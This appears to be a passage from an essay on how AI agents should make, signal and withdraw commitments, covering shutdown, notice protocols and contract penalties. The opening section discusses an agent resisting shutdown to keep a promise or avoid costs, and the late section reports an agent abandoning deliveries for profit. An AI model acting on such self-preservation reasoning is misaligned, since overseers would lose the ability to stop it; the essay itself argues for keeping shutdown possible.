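S's company can't release itself from the promise to B, but it must be able to stop S, because S might malfunction or an attacker might take control of it. An agent that treated its promises as a reason to keep running would be dangerous in those cases.

In September 2026 Microsoft published a draft code of conduct for its own AI models. According to Reuters' *Microsoft drafts code of conduct to keep its AI under human control* (2026), the draft would require the models never to resist correction or shutdown, and to treat any violation of the code as a failure. Hennis (2026), in *Microsoft's AI Code Of Conduct Puts You Second*, explains that a model must therefore let a task fail if finishing it would meaningfully violate the code. Gibson (2026), in *Microsoft sets out humanist AI code*, adds that agents that a model passes work to must also honour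 shutdown. Microsoft was not yet training models on the draft and plans to use a revised version from 2027, so the code describes how Microsoft wants its models to behave but is not evidence that they do.

Under such a code, S would have to stop on Friday morning if its company told it to, even with B's client waiting. The company would still have an obligation to B under the promise, because the order concerns only the company's control over S. Hennis notes that the draft's chain of command governs the model's behaviour and leaves legal and contractual obligations as they were. S's company could still have an employee hand over the machines, buy the time from another supplier, or compensate B.

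Contract law already allows for this separation. The Restatement, an influential summary of American law quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Philosophy of Contract Law*, defines a contract partly as a promise for whose breach the law gives a remedy. That remedy can be money. If S's company stops S on Friday and then pays B $500, B ends up with the $250 it would have made had S delivered. Promises made through representatives are also an old problem, and the seventeenth-century jurist Hugo Grotius considered in *On Promises* what follows when ambassadors exceed their instructions.

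The separation also prevents an abuse. If stopping S cancelled the company's debt to B, the company could switch S off whenever a rival offered a dollar more than B, then sell the slot through another agent. If the company can stop S at any time and for any reason but still has to make up B's $500 loss, doing this is profitable only when the rival offers more than $1,000.

Unlike the company, B can grant a release from the promise but can't order S to stop or keep running. Hennis reads the Microsoft draft as giving messages from other AI systems no authority by default. That needn't prevent S from accepting a release, because B is giving up a claim rather than giving S an order, and S's company will normally want S to stop work that is no longer owed to anyone.

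Compensation reduces safety by making it more expensive to stop an agent. One missed delivery costs the company $500, but if S has made ten thousand similar promises, the bill could reach $5 million. The company might then hesitate to stop an agent it suspects of misbehaving. It could limit how much S may promise at once, or insure against the loss. It could also offer B a cheaper promise that excludes stops for safety, but B would then need a way to check that a stop really was for safety.

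The bill could also influence S. If S is instructed to maximise profit, it has a reason to avoid a shutdown that would cost its company $500. The requirement to accept shutdown therefore can't depend on S's calculation of profit and loss. S should stop when an authorised person tells it to, and leave the company to decide whether stopping is worth the money.

This counts against binding S with a program that refuses any order to stop from S's own company and obeys only B. A short program that releases the machines may fall outside a code written for AI models, but the company still couldn't intervene if something went wrong. More safely, S's company could leave a $500 deposit with the marketplace on Monday, to go to B if no machines arrive on Friday, regardless of who stopped S or why. The company then can't take back the money, but it can always stop the agent. The deposit also protects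 B if the company can't pay.

Money won't make up for every loss, so if B needs the machines to keep a hospital's records available, it should have a second supplier ready instead of looking for an agent that nobody can switch off. B should also find out how long S has permission to run. The Microsoft draft, as Hennis describes it, sets an agreed stopping condition for autonomous work, and the model needs new authorisation to continue past it. If S's permission ends on Thursday, B has little reason to rely on its promise to act on Friday unless someone renews that permission or takes over the work.

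When the company stops S early in the week, B needs to know by Wednesday so that it can buy replacement machines. S may no longer be running to tell B, so the company needs another way to send the message.

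## How should a withdrawal be signalled?

If S drops B's job, B can break even only if it finds out by the end of Wednesday. S may not know whom to tell, its message may cross with one of B's, or the network may lose the message. If S's company has switched S off, S can't send one.

### Whom to tell

Computer scientists worked on the duty to give notice in the early 1990s. In *Commitments and conventions*, Jennings separates a commitment from its convention, a rule for when an agent should reconsider the commitment and what it should do if it drops it. Jennings gives a sample convention for agents that must limit their messages. An agent that drops a commitment unfulfilled always tells the agents that depend on it strongly, but tells those that depend on it weakly only if the network has spare capacity.

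A dependency is strong if the agent relying on it cannot succeed without it, and weak if there is another source. B's dependence on S is therefore weak until the end of Wednesday, while B can buy elsewhere, and strong from Thursday. Under the sample convention, S might say nothing on Tuesday, when the news would save B $250, but would be sure to write on Thursday, when B can do little about it. S should instead prioritize the messages that could save the recipient the most. To do that, S has to know what B has at stake, which it can learn from a reliance notice.

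Jennings also points out that asking for the resource isn't enough. B should ask S on Monday to adopt a convention that includes reporting changes, and the two may have to negotiate over it. A marketplace could avoid the negotiation by requiring everyone to use the same convention.

*On Acting Together* (Levesque, Cohen and Nunes, 1990) derives the duty to give notice from what it means to do something together. Its example is a convoy, in which one driver leads another home. If each driver merely intends to do his part, a leader who realises he doesn't know the way can just speed off. The convoy can also break up when neither driver has given up. If the follower pulls over with engine trouble, the leader may conclude that the follower now knows his way home, and drive on.

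Their solution is a joint persistent goal. Both drivers keep the goal until they mutually believe that they have achieved it, that it is impossible, or that the reason for it has gone. They mutually believe something when both believe it, both believe that both believe it, and so on without end. A driver who privately discovers that the goal is impossible drops it but takes on the goal of making its impossibility mutually believed. By the same logic, if S lost its machines in a fire, it would still have to tell B before it was finished with the deal.

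This fits S and B imperfectly. A better offer from a rival doesn't make Friday's job impossible or pointless, so under the theory S can't leave for that offer unless the two had agreed to allow it. Levesque and colleagues also assume that agents can always reach the right mutual belief, but Jennings notes that they can't if the network doesn't guarantee message delivery.

### When messages cross

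Agents can end up disagreeing even if every message arrives. Chopra and Singh describe a seller's cancellation crossing with a customer's payment. The same thing could happen on Monday between S and B:

| Time | S | B |
|---|---|---|
| 10:00 | Offers Friday's computing time | |
| 10:01 | | Receives the offer |
| 10:05 | Sends a cancellation | Sends an acceptance |
| 10:06 | Receives the acceptance and considers it too late | Receives the cancellation and considers it too late |

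B now believes that S owes it the machines, while S believes it owes nothing. Both read the messages correctly, but they saw them in different orders. B may then spend $150 on preparation.

To prevent this, S and B have to agree beforehand whether acceptance or cancellation takes precedence. If acceptance does, S must reply to B's late acceptance with a new message confirming that it owes the time. If cancellation does, B must reply to S's cancellation with a release. Either reply makes their records match again.

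Chopra and Singh see no fundamental reason to prefer one rule over the other, and they set aside the problem of cheating. If acceptance wins, B could read the cancellation, then accept and pretend that the messages had crossed. If cancellation wins, S could likewise read the acceptance and then cancel. For S and B, it seems better for acceptance to win, because B starts spending once it has accepted, whereas S can limit its exposure by putting a short deadline on the offer. Under the opposite rule, B should spend nothing until S has confirmed.

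Repeated messages cause similar trouble. Suppose B declines the offer while S, having heard nothing, sends it again. B might take the second copy for a new offer, while S will soon read that B has declined. Under Chopra and Singh's rules, repeating an offer has no effect, so S has to attach a new identifier if it wants to make the same offer again.

Chopra and Singh prove that, with a few more rules of this kind, the agents stay aligned. This means that once all messages have arrived and the agents have sent any replies the rules require, the promisor recognises every commitment that the promisee thinks it has. They regard the opposite mismatch, in which only the promisor thinks the commitment exists, as harmless, but it wouldn't be harmless to S, which might keep machines idle for a buyer that had gone elsewhere.

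The proof assumes that the network delivers every message, and that one agent's messages to another arrive in the order they were sent. Chopra, Christie and Singh (2019), in *An Evaluation of Communication Protocol Languages for Engineering Multiagent Systems*, later argued against relying on the network for this. Messages may go missing or arrive out of order, so the agents themselves have to make the protocol work.

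### When messages go missing

S could ask B to acknowledge its messages. But B wouldn't know whether its acknowledgement had arrived, so S would have to acknowledge that too. *Knowledge and Common Knowledge in a Distributed Environment* (Halpern and Moses, 1990) explains why this never ends, using the coordinated attack problem. Two generals camp on separate hills. They win if they attack together, but one who attacks alone loses. They can communicate only by messenger, and the enemy may capture him. Neither general will attack without being sure that the other will.

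S and B would have the same problem if they wanted to move the job from Friday to Thursday. If only one of them switches, the machines stand idle on one day and B has no machines on the other. Suppose they had a protocol that guaranteed they would choose the same day and sometimes led them to choose Thursday.

1. Take the case where they choose Thursday after the fewest delivered messages.
2. The sender of the last message can't tell whether it arrived, so it switches to Thursday either way.
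3. Since both always choose the same day, the other agent must also switch even if the last message goes missing.
4. They would therefore have chosen Thursday with one message fewer, which contradicts step 1.

The only remaining possibility is that the fewest messages needed is zero, but then S and B would switch days without communicating. So no number of acknowledgements can guarantee that the change is safe.

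Making random choices reduces the risk that agents end up disagreeing, but the risk falls slowly as they exchange more rounds of messages. In *An Epistemic Analysis of Random Coordinated Attack*, Lehnherr and Rajsbaum (2026) study protocols that always make the change if both sides want it and every message arrives. They prove that with R rounds, an adversary that picks which messages to destroy can make the agents disagree with a probability of at least 1/R. An algorithm by George Varghese and Nancy Lynch achieves this minimum, so even 100 rounds leave a 1% risk. The risk is easier to reduce on ordinary networks, which mostly lose messages by accident. If each copy of a message independently has a one in ten chance of being lost, three copies will all be lost only once in a thousand times.

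An ordinary withdrawal is also much easier than a coordinated attack, because S and B don't have to act together. B only needs to learn that S is pulling out, which takes one delivered message. S needs an acknowledgement only if its own next step depends on B having heard, and it can resend the notice until it gets one. Even joint action may need less shared belief than theorists once thought. Friedenberg and Halpern (2023) show that agents can act jointly using variants of common belief that are easier to achieve.

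### What silence should mean

B needs to know what to assume if it hears nothing, however often S resends its messages. One default is that the commitment stands until S cancels it. S then writes by Wednesday only if it won't deliver, and B takes silence to mean that S will deliver. The other default is that the commitment lapses unless S renews it. S then writes by Wednesday only if it will deliver, and B responds to silence by buying replacement machines for $750.

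Let p be the chance that S will deliver and ℓ the chance that a message goes missing. Assume that S has decided by Wednesday and that B follows the default. As before, B makes $250 if it counts on S and S delivers, loses $250 if it counts on S and S doesn't, and breaks even if it buys replacements.

| Default | Message S may need to send | If it goes missing | Average cost to B |
|---|---|---|---|
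| Stands until cancelled | Cancellation, with probability 1 − p | B counts on S and loses $250 | 250ℓ(1 − p) |
| Lapses unless renewed | Renewal, with probability p | B buys replacements and misses a $250 gain | 250ℓp |

With perfect communication, B would average 250p under either default. Subtracting the costs in the table gives:

stands until cancelled: 250p − 250ℓ(1 − p)

lapses unless renewed: 250p − 250ℓp

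B averages $250ℓ(1 − 2p) more under the second default, which requires renewal, so B does better with renewal when p is below 0.5 and worse when p is above 0.5. If one message in ten goes missing and p is 0.4, B averages $90 with renewal and $85 without. If p is 0.8, it averages $180 with renewal and $195 without.

More generally, if B gains G when S delivers and loses L when S lets it down, renewal is better for B when p is below L / (G + L). This threshold is also the break-even probability for relying on S. The two match because a missing message leaves B with the default, so the default should be whatever B would do if S never sent messages.

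The choice also affects S. If running the machines costs $300 and S can't find another buyer after Wednesday, a lost renewal costs S a $200 profit. The pair's total loss is then $450 from a lost renewal and $250 from a lost cancellation. Renewal is better for the pair only if 450p is less than 250(1 − p), so p must be below about 0.36.

These sums assume that the network loses both kinds of message equally often and that S can always write. But if S has crashed, or its company has switched it off, it can't send a cancellation or a renewal. Under the second default, B will correctly take that silence as a no. Suppose that one withdrawal in five happens this way and that the network loses only 1% of messages. At p = 0.8, missing cancellations cost B $10.40 on average and missing renewals cost it $2. Renewal is then better for B until p reaches about 0.95. So even a reliable supplier should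 probably send renewals if it might stop without warning.

The drawback is that S could get out of its promise just by keeping quiet. S and B can avoid this by agreeing that if S says nothing on Wednesday, B should assume it needs to buy elsewhere, but S will still have to answer for not renewing.

An expiry date takes effect without any message. Levesque and colleagues mention one as a way to release partners who can't agree on whether their goal is still achievable. *Tosca* (King, Günay and colleagues, 2017) builds deadlines into the commitment itself. In its example, a merchant's offer expires if the customer hasn't paid within ten units of time after the quote, and the merchant is in violation if the goods don't ship within five units after payment. Both sides must know when the period started, though. If S counts from sending its offer and B counts from receiving it, they may disagree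 about whether the offer is still open in the last few minutes.

### What a notice should contain

Suppose a cooling fault on Tuesday leaves S with only half the machines it promised. A useful notice might look like this:

| Part of the notice | What S writes |
|---|---|
| Which commitment | Booking 17, version 2: computing time for B on Friday |
| Who is withdrawing it, and by what authority | S, with its company's signed permission to manage bookings |
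| From when | Immediately; sent on Tuesday at 14:00 |
| How much of it | Half the machines; the rest will be ready on Friday |
| Why | Cooling fault, with the data centre's report attached |
| What S offers instead | The missing hours on Saturday, or a place with another supplier, T |

B needs the version number because the two agents may have changed the terms since Monday. In the responsibility-centred mechanism that Nguyen and colleagues propose, an agent that refers to an old version gets an error identifying the current one. A second copy of a message has no effect, so agents can safely resend it.

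A notice without proof of authority would make fraud easy. R, the rival buyer, could write to B in S's name, wait for B to buy elsewhere, and take the slot. When S and B make the deal, S's company should also give B a way to recognise the company's signature, in case it has to stop S and send the notice itself.

Under Chopra and Singh's rules, an agent can't cancel part of a commitment while the whole still stands. If S cancels the whole booking and then promises half of it, the new promise has no effect, because the rules treat it as a repeat of something S has already promised. S therefore has to cancel the old booking and create a smaller one with a new identifier. It should do both in one message, because if only the cancellation arrives, B will buy a full set of replacements.

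S's reason for withdrawing affects what B does next. A cooling fault may also have affected other suppliers in the same building, whereas if R made a better offer, B can infer that S has working machines and might still sell them at a higher price. The notice should also make clear that it is a withdrawal. "We may have trouble on Friday" is a warning that gives B a reason to look up other prices, but S still owes the machines.

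### Checking before acting

B may plan on Monday, sign its client on Tuesday and have its last chance to buy replacements on Wednesday. S's status can change between these steps, so B should check that status just before each step that would be expensive to undo.

Asking has an advantage over waiting for news because B can't tell when S's cancellation has gone missing. If B asks and gets no answer, it knows to ask again or buy elsewhere. Suppose that p is 0.8, one message in ten goes missing and the commitment stands until cancelled. Lost cancellations then cost B $5 on average, so a reliable check on Wednesday evening is worth up to $5. A check on Wednesday can't rule out a withdrawal on Thursday unless S also promises that its answer will hold until Friday.

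Existing standards provide some of the messages needed. The Foundation for Intelligent Physical Agents (FIPA), a standards body, included a cancel message in its 2002 specifications for communication between agents. An agent sends this message when it no longer wants another agent to do something, so B could use it to release S, but it isn't meant for S to back out with. S could send a refusal before agreeing, or report a failure after trying and failing, but neither quite fits a supplier that has agreed and then finds a better customer.

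Agent2Agent (A2A), a protocol that Google released in 2025, lets one agent ask another to cancel a task. The second agent tries to stop, but it may be too late if the task has already finished. It can also report that it has rejected or failed the task. From these labels, B can tell what has happened to the work, but not what S still owes. A2A had reached version 1.0.1 by 2026, so developers should check these details against the current specification. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that their messages, which cover commitments more fully, could run as an extension to A2A.

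Under Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), also from 2025, a user signs a mandate that describes what an agent may buy and can include an expiry time. The expiry time protects the user from an agent acting on old instructions, but it doesn't help a buyer whose supplier backs out before the mandate expires.

Credential status lists come closest to what B needs when it checks. A credential is a signed digital statement, such as a licence or a proof of employment. Under the standard that the World Wide Web Consortium adopted in 2025, the issuer publishes a list with an entry for each credential, and anyone who receives a credential can look up whether the issuer has revoked it permanently or suspended it temporarily. S's company could publish the status of S's bookings in a similar way and update it even when S isn't running. But B would learn of a change only by checking the list, and it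 might be reading an old copy, so S's company should still send a notice.

### Passing a withdrawal along a chain

Suppose S rents its machines from another agent, T, and T pulls out at noon on Tuesday. S still owes B the computing time. If S spends a day looking for other machines before telling B, B has only twelve hours left to buy its own. If the chain had one more agent that also waited a day, B would find out too late. S should therefore warn B immediately and keep looking.

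A notice is also more likely to be lost when it has to pass along a chain. If each link loses one notice in ten, a notice sent from T to S, from S to B and from B to B's client will arrive only 73% of the time. But agents that pass on every small change can set off a flood of messages. Jennings describes a planning system whose agents avoided this by reporting only significant changes. For S, a change is significant if it could affect whether B gets its machines.

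Releases go the other way, from B to S to T. If B's client calls off the job on Tuesday, B should release S, and S should release T if S has no other use for the machines. Otherwise T will keep preparing for a cancelled job.

An agent sometimes needs to know about a message that was sent to someone else. In one of King and colleagues' examples, a customer pays an escrow service, which holds the money until the goods arrive. The payment obliges the merchant to ship, but the merchant doesn't know about the payment until someone tells it. Tosca uses the commitments to determine which messages the agents may need to forward, and to whom.

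The responsibility-centred mechanism makes each agent manage the work it has handed out. The agent records which commitments support which others. If one fails, the agent closes it and looks for a replacement. The agent remains answerable for its own promise, and unrelated work continues. If a commitment ends, the agent also closes or releases the ones that existed only to support it.

Nguyen and colleagues tested this with teams of sixteen agents. In the main tests, they divided the tools among the agents so that none could finish a task alone. On Claw-Eval, a benchmark of office-style tasks with deliberately introduced failures, teams running on GPT-5.4 scored 72.8 out of 100, compared with 66.5 for the best of ten other ways of organising the agents. With Qwen3-4B, a much smaller model, the scores were 63.0 and 44.3.

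The GPT-5.4 teams reported every failure and changed course after 99% of them, and 67% of those changes fixed or got around the problem. Seven of the ten rival systems also reported more than 90% of failures, but most were much worse at fixing them. GPTSwarm, for example, reported 95% and changed course just as often, but only 32.5% of its changes worked. Reporting a failure is evidently not enough if no agent is responsible for dealing with it.

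The researchers also removed parts of the mechanism one at a time. The responsibility score in the table is the average of the three percentages above and the share of the work the team completed.

| Version | Task score | Responsibility score |
|---|---|---|
| Full mechanism | 72.8 | 82.8 |
| Without links between supporting commitments | 60.8 | 68.9 |
| Without a status for each commitment | 56.6 | 47.8 |
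| Without the standard messages | 46.7 | 69.3 |

Removing the links lowered the teams' task scores by 12 points, which supports keeping a record of what depends on what. But the failures in these tests were mostly things like tool errors and missing items, and all the agents shared a goal, so none stood to gain by dropping a commitment or hiding that it had. Under this mechanism, S could report a problem but would have to wait for B to close the booking, because only the agent that asked for the work can end a commitment early. That is reasonable within a team, but S's company would want a way to withdraw even if B didn't reply, and B would want to be sure that S couldn't withdraw without penalty.

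## What should a withdrawal cost?

In the contract net protocol, which the computer scientist Reid Smith published in 1980, an agent that had given a task to another could end the contract without penalty by sending a termination message, even if the other agent had already done part of the work. Sandholm and Lesser (2001), in *Leveled Commitment Contracts and Strategic Breach*, explain that this worked because the agents were cooperative and didn't mind losing some effort without compensation. B would mind, since S could drop B on Friday for an extra dollar if it could withdraw without penalty.

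Designers of systems for self-interested agents usually went to the other extreme and made every contract binding, so that S would have to turn down $2,000. A possible compromise is the contingency contract, which lists the events that change what each side owes. Sandholm and Lesser see three problems with it: the companies may not foresee every event that matters, there are soon too many combinations of events to write down, and S may lie about an event that only S can observe, such as a fault in its machines.

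### Paying to leave

*Advantages of a Leveled Commitment Contracting Protocol* (1996) introduced an alternative, the leveled commitment contract, which has a price and two penalties, one for each side. Either side may leave by paying its penalty to the other, after which neither owes anything more. The side that leaves doesn't have to give a reason, so nobody has to check one. Very high penalties make the contract binding in practice, and penalties of zero make it worthless.

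In their main example, a customer needs a task done and a supplier can do it. (They call the customer the "contractor", the reverse of everyday usage.) Either may find a better deal elsewhere. The customer's cheapest alternative is equally likely to cost anything from 0 to 100, and the supplier's best alternative is equally likely to pay anything from 0 to 110. The customer and supplier must decide on a contract before they know these figures. Later, each learns its own alternative but not the other's.

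No binding contract suits both the customer and the supplier. A customer that waits will pay 50 on average, so it won't agree to pay more than 50. A supplier that waits will earn 55 on average, so it won't agree to accept less than 55.

Now suppose they agree on a price of 52.5, with a penalty of 30 for the customer and 20 for the supplier, and that the supplier has to decide first whether to leave. The reasoning runs backwards from the last decision:

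1. If the supplier has left, the customer is already free and has no reason to pay a penalty.
2. If the supplier has stayed, the customer leaves when its alternative plus the penalty of 30 comes to less than 52.5. Its alternative must therefore cost less than 22.5, which has a probability of 22.5%.
3. A supplier with an alternative worth w gets w − 20 by leaving. If it stays, it gets w + 30 when the customer leaves and 52.5 when the customer doesn't.

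The supplier should therefore leave only if

w − 20 > 0.225(w + 30) + 0.775 × 52.5

which means that w must be above about 87.0. A supplier that ignored the customer's next move would leave at anything above 72.5. Between 72.5 and 87.0, the supplier has a better offer that would more than cover its penalty, but it stays in the hope that the customer will leave first. It would then be free to take the better offer and would collect 30 instead of paying 20.

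The contract still makes both sides better off:

| | Customer's average | Supplier's average | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No contract | −50 | 55 | 5 |
| Binding contract at 52.5 | −52.5 | 52.5 | 0 |
| Leveled commitment contract | −45.8 | 61.7 | 15.9 |
| Contract ends whenever that raises the total | | | 20.2 |

The last row shows the best total the two could reach if each could see the other's alternative. If the supplier left whenever its alternative paid more than 72.5, the total would be about 17.8, so waiting accounts for a little under half of the gap between 15.9 and 20.2. Some of the contracts that survive are wasteful. For example, if the supplier's alternative pays 80 and the customer's costs 30, neither leaves. If the supplier left and paid the penalty, it would earn a net 60 instead of 52.5, and the customer would pay a net 10 instead of 52.5.

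B could have the same reason to wait. Suppose S's penalty is $500 and B's is $200, and B's client calls off the job on Thursday. B can leave and pay $200, or it can stay and see whether S leaves. If S leaves, B receives $500. If S doesn't, B pays $500 for machines it can't use. B therefore does better on average by keeping quiet if S is more than 30% likely to leave. While B waits, S keeps machines free for a job that no longer exists.

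Sandholm and Lesser also prove that for any binding contract, there is a leveled one that gives both sides a higher average payoff, provided there is some chance that the customer will find a price below what the supplier can expect to earn elsewhere. They prove this by setting the customer's penalty so that the supplier does as well on average when the customer leaves as when it stays. This is roughly the standard legal measure of compensation for a broken contract.

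### What S should pay B

That measure is expectation damages, which leave the promisee as well off as if the promisor had performed. Reliance damages leave the promisee as well off as if the promisor had never promised. If S withdraws on Friday, B loses $250 instead of making $250, so expectation damages are $500 and reliance damages are $250.

If S switches to a rival that offers V, the two together are better off only if S's gain of V − 500 exceeds B's loss, so V must be above $1,000. Economists call a withdrawal that passes this test an efficient breach. Whether S withdraws in the right cases depends on what it has to pay:

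| S pays B on Friday | S withdraws if V is above | Example of a bad result |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $500 | At $600, S gains $100 and B loses $500 |
| $250 (reliance damages) | $750 | At $800, S gains $50 and B is still $250 short |
| $500 (expectation damages) | $1,000 | None |
| $1,500 | $2,000 | At $1,800, S stays, although switching would gain the two $800 |

If S withdraws by Wednesday, B breaks even and loses only the $250 profit it would have made, so withdrawal is efficient if V is above $750. Expectation damages fall to $250, so S would withdraw only if V is above $750. Reliance damages fall to zero, so S would withdraw even if V were $501.

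No single penalty works for the whole week. If it is always $500, S will refuse a rival's $900 on Tuesday, although accepting would make S and B together $150 better off. If it is always $250, S will accept $800 on Friday and leave S and B together $200 worse off. A penalty of $250 until the end of Wednesday and $500 after that avoids both mistakes. It also gives S a reason to report a cooling fault on Tuesday instead of hoping it will go away. Sandholm and Lesser suggest rising penalties for a different reason, to stop agents from endlessly leaving and re-signing contracts.

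Shavell (2003) argues in *Economic Analysis of Contract Law* that a contract's terms should be judged by what both sides would want when they sign, because the price can change to reflect the terms. This is his reply to an objection B might raise, that S shouldn't be able to pay to withdraw at all. In one example, a buyer values a painting or some other existing good at 100 and agrees to pay 70. An outsider will bid the seller 50, 90 or 150, with probabilities of 50%, 10% and 40%. If the seller owes only 10 for withdrawing, it will accept the bid of 90, although the buyer values the good more highly. If the seller instead owes full compensation and the price rises to 79.5, the buyer's average gain goes from 20 to 20.5 and the seller's average income from 99 to 99.5, so both prefer this contract.

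Shavell extends this argument to answer the charge that breach is immoral. A contract that covered every possible event would have allowed the seller to withdraw when the good was worth more to somebody else. Few contracts are that detailed, and Shavell's *Damage Measures for Breach of Contract* (1980) treats damages as a substitute for the missing terms. On this view, a seller that withdraws and pays full compensation does what the two sides really agreed. Breach is then wrong only when the damages are too low to prevent a withdrawal that the two sides would have ruled out.

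Raz and Scanlon would not accept this, since S promised B machines, not a choice between machines and money. The argument also relies on a guess about what B would have agreed to. A leveled commitment contract avoids that guess because B has accepted the exit price in advance, so S keeps to the deal whether it delivers or pays.

The case for letting S pay to withdraw is also weaker if the rival can deal with B directly. B could then insist on the machines and resell them. Doing the job gets B $900, while reselling gets it V minus the $100 it would owe its client, so B will resell when V is above $1,000, the same threshold as before. Shavell finds that forcing the seller to perform is then as good as making it pay full compensation, and better if courts tend to underestimate the buyer's loss. This works only if B can transfer its slot and the rival can find B.

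### When compensation encourages too much reliance

Full compensation makes S choose well, but it can lead B to spend too much on work that depends on S. Suppose B could spend another $90 tailoring its client's job, for which the client would pay another $100. S delivers 80% of the time, and the work is wasted if it doesn't. On average, the extra work brings in $80 and costs $90, so B shouldn't do it. But if S owes full compensation, B gets the extra $100 from either its client or S, so it does the work and makes $10 for certain.

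Shavell was the first to analyse this problem and found that reliance damages tend to make it worse. B would get its $90 back if S withdrew, so it would again risk nothing. The spending would also raise what S owes for withdrawing on Friday from $250 to $340. S would then need an offer above $840 to leave, so B could waste money to make S less likely to withdraw.

One remedy is to base the compensation on what a sensible buyer would have spent. S would owe $500 however much B did, and B would lose $10 on average by doing the extra work. To calculate the right figure, a court would need to know things like how B's spending affects its income and how likely S is to receive better offers. The two companies usually know more than a court does, so they can set the figure in the contract themselves, as parties do with the penalties in a leveled commitment contract.

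A fixed penalty also gives B a reason to act on a warning. If S withdraws on Tuesday and must cover B's losses, B ends up with the same amount whether or not it buys replacement machines. If S instead pays a fixed $250, B ends up with $250 if it buys them and nothing if it doesn't.

Foreseeability is another limit. Shavell describes an English case, *Hadley v. Baxendale*, in which a factory could not run until a broken mill shaft was replaced, but the carrier transporting the shaft did not know this. In such cases, courts tend to award only the loss the promisor was likely to have expected when it made the contract. This gives a buyer with unusually high stakes a reason to say so beforehand, although the seller may charge it more. For agents, this suggests that B should tell S what it has at stake before they agree on a price. If B could raise S's liability afterwards just by sending a message,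 S would again be insuring whatever B chose to spend.

S may also want a cap for its own protection. Shavell gives the example of a small toolmaker that supplies a car manufacturer. If the toolmaker fails to deliver, the production line stops, and the toolmaker could not bear the full loss or would charge a very high price for the risk. Both sides may prefer a lower payment, even if the toolmaker then withdraws too often. This argument is stronger for a cooling fault than for a better offer, because a supplier that has to refuse $2,000 only misses a windfall. But setting a lower penalty for faults than for better offers would give S a reason to report a fault whenever it received a better offer.

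### Who sets the penalty

A marketplace could set one withdrawal penalty for everybody, or each pair of agents could negotiate its own. *Negotiation Over Decommitment Penalty* (An and Lesser, 2011) compared the two approaches in simulated markets where many customers and suppliers made and left contracts over time. When agents negotiated the penalty together with the price, their total welfare was higher than with a fixed penalty or one set as a percentage of the price. This held whether or not the agents thought ahead.

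The result isn't obvious, because each agent negotiates for itself and may push for a penalty that is bad for the pair. A designer who knew everything about a pair could do at least as well, but nobody has that information in a sizeable market.

*Algorithms for Optimizing Leveled Commitment Contracts* (Sandholm, Sikka and Norden, 1999) provides methods that negotiating agents can use to calculate when each side will leave a given contract, and which price and penalties maximise the total gain. It also extends these methods to contracts among more than two agents. Sandholm and Lesser advise bargaining over the price first and then fitting the penalties to it, because if agents fix the penalties first, some ways of sharing the gains may make the gains smaller.

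The supplier and customer must also choose a procedure for leaving. Either may decide first, or both may decide at the same time. If both leave at once, they may each pay the penalty or neither may pay. For a given contract, these rules lead to different decisions. But *Revenue Equivalence of Leveled Commitment Contracts* (Sandholm and Zhou, 1999) proves that they all produce the same expected combined payoff when the price and penalties are optimal for the rule in use. The proof assumes that agents care only about their average result. Deciding in turn has a practical advantage, since the second agent doesn't have to guess what the first will do.

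The penalty can also be calculated afterwards from the loss, rather than fixed in advance. In the US government's auctions of radio spectrum, bidders could retract a bid, but if the licence then sold for less, they had to pay the difference. The government could not lose from a retraction, but bidders had to decide whether to retract before they knew what it would cost.

By 2001, Mitsubishi had applied leveled commitment contracts to an electronic market for recycling construction waste in Japan, and other groups had used them for automated negotiation in manufacturing and in a digital library.

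### How people and language models respond

These calculations assume that each side works out the best moment to leave and expects the other to do the same. People don't reliably do this. *Human-Agent Decision-making* (Kraus, 2016) reviews years of experiments in which software agents negotiated with people. One simulated a fishing dispute between Canada and Spain in which agreements were not enforceable and either side could walk out. An agent that followed the game-theoretic solution never changed its offer, and the people facing it became frustrated and often reached no agreement. In another game, players made deals and then chose how much of each to honour. An agent that used machine learning to predict people's behaviour did significantly better than people did in both roles. If B is a person, S should probably use the past behaviour of similar customers to estimate when B will leave.

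Language-model agents seem to follow the theory much more closely. *Does a Renegotiable Option Protect Investment Between LLM Agents?* (Yao, Ye and colleagues, 2026) tested them on what economists call the hold-up problem. A supplier can spend $8,000 adapting a unit for one customer, which raises its value to that customer from $10,000 to $22,000. Nobody else wants the unit. Without an agreed price, the customer can wait until the supplier has spent the money and then offer almost nothing. The supplier does better to accept than to refuse, so a supplier that sees this coming doesn't adapt the unit.

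One remedy is an option, which gives the customer the right to buy at $15,000. Under a strict option, there can be no sale at any other price. Under a renegotiable one, the customer can let the option lapse for free and make its own offer. The figures for people come from an earlier laboratory experiment by Eva Hoppe and Patrick Schmitz, and those for AI agents from games between Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol:

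| Contract | People: supplier adapted | AI agents: supplier adapted |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.5% | 0% |
| Renegotiable option | 67.2% | 0% |
| Strict option | 90.9% | 100% |

Hoppe and Schmitz think a contract gives people a sense of what they are entitled to, even if the other side can get out of it. The AI agents in Yao and colleagues' study showed no sign of this. All 768 supplier agents that were asked to consider a low offer after paying for the adaptation accepted it. Leaving out the instruction to maximise profit made no difference to whether suppliers adapted.

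A flat exit fee would not have fixed the renegotiable option. The customer would compare the fee with the $15,000 price, and that comparison is the same whether or not the supplier has adapted the unit. The customer would always let the option lapse if the fee were lower than the price and always buy if it were higher, so the supplier would earn nothing extra by adapting. Yao and colleagues note that breach remedies can protect an investment that raises the investor's own gain, as B's does when it prepares for its client. If S customised its machines for B's benefit, a penalty on B for leaving would protect S much less.

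The games were one-off deals without free-form messages between agents, so they don't show how agents behave when they care about their reputations. The games also didn't vary the size of a withdrawal penalty, but behaviour that Sajja and colleagues describe suggests penalties would have an effect. In one ContractSim game, a supplier running on Claude Opus 5 delivered on schedule until the remaining payments no longer covered its ingredient costs, then stopped because it judged that forfeiting the payments was cheaper than delivering. An agent that reasons this way would probably keep delivering if a penalty made stopping cost more than it saved. ContractSim imposed no penalties, so it did not test this prediction.

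### When the sums are wrong

The agents in Sandholm and Lesser's main model know how likely each alternative is. An agent that misjudges these odds can lose money. Suppose a supplier must accept or refuse a safe job worth 55 today, and has no other work if it refuses. Another customer offers it 60, with the right to withdraw by paying 10. That customer will withdraw if it finds an alternative that costs less than 50. The supplier thinks the alternatives cost between 50 and 150, so it is certain it will earn 60. If they really cost between 0 and 100, the customer will withdraw half the time, and the supplier will earn only 35 on average.

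In that example, the supplier bears the loss from its own mistake. If both sides may receive better offers, one side's mistake can also hurt the other, because it changes when the mistaken side withdraws. S might therefore need to estimate both what offers B will get and what B believes about S's offers. Two agents that have just met will have little evidence for either estimate.

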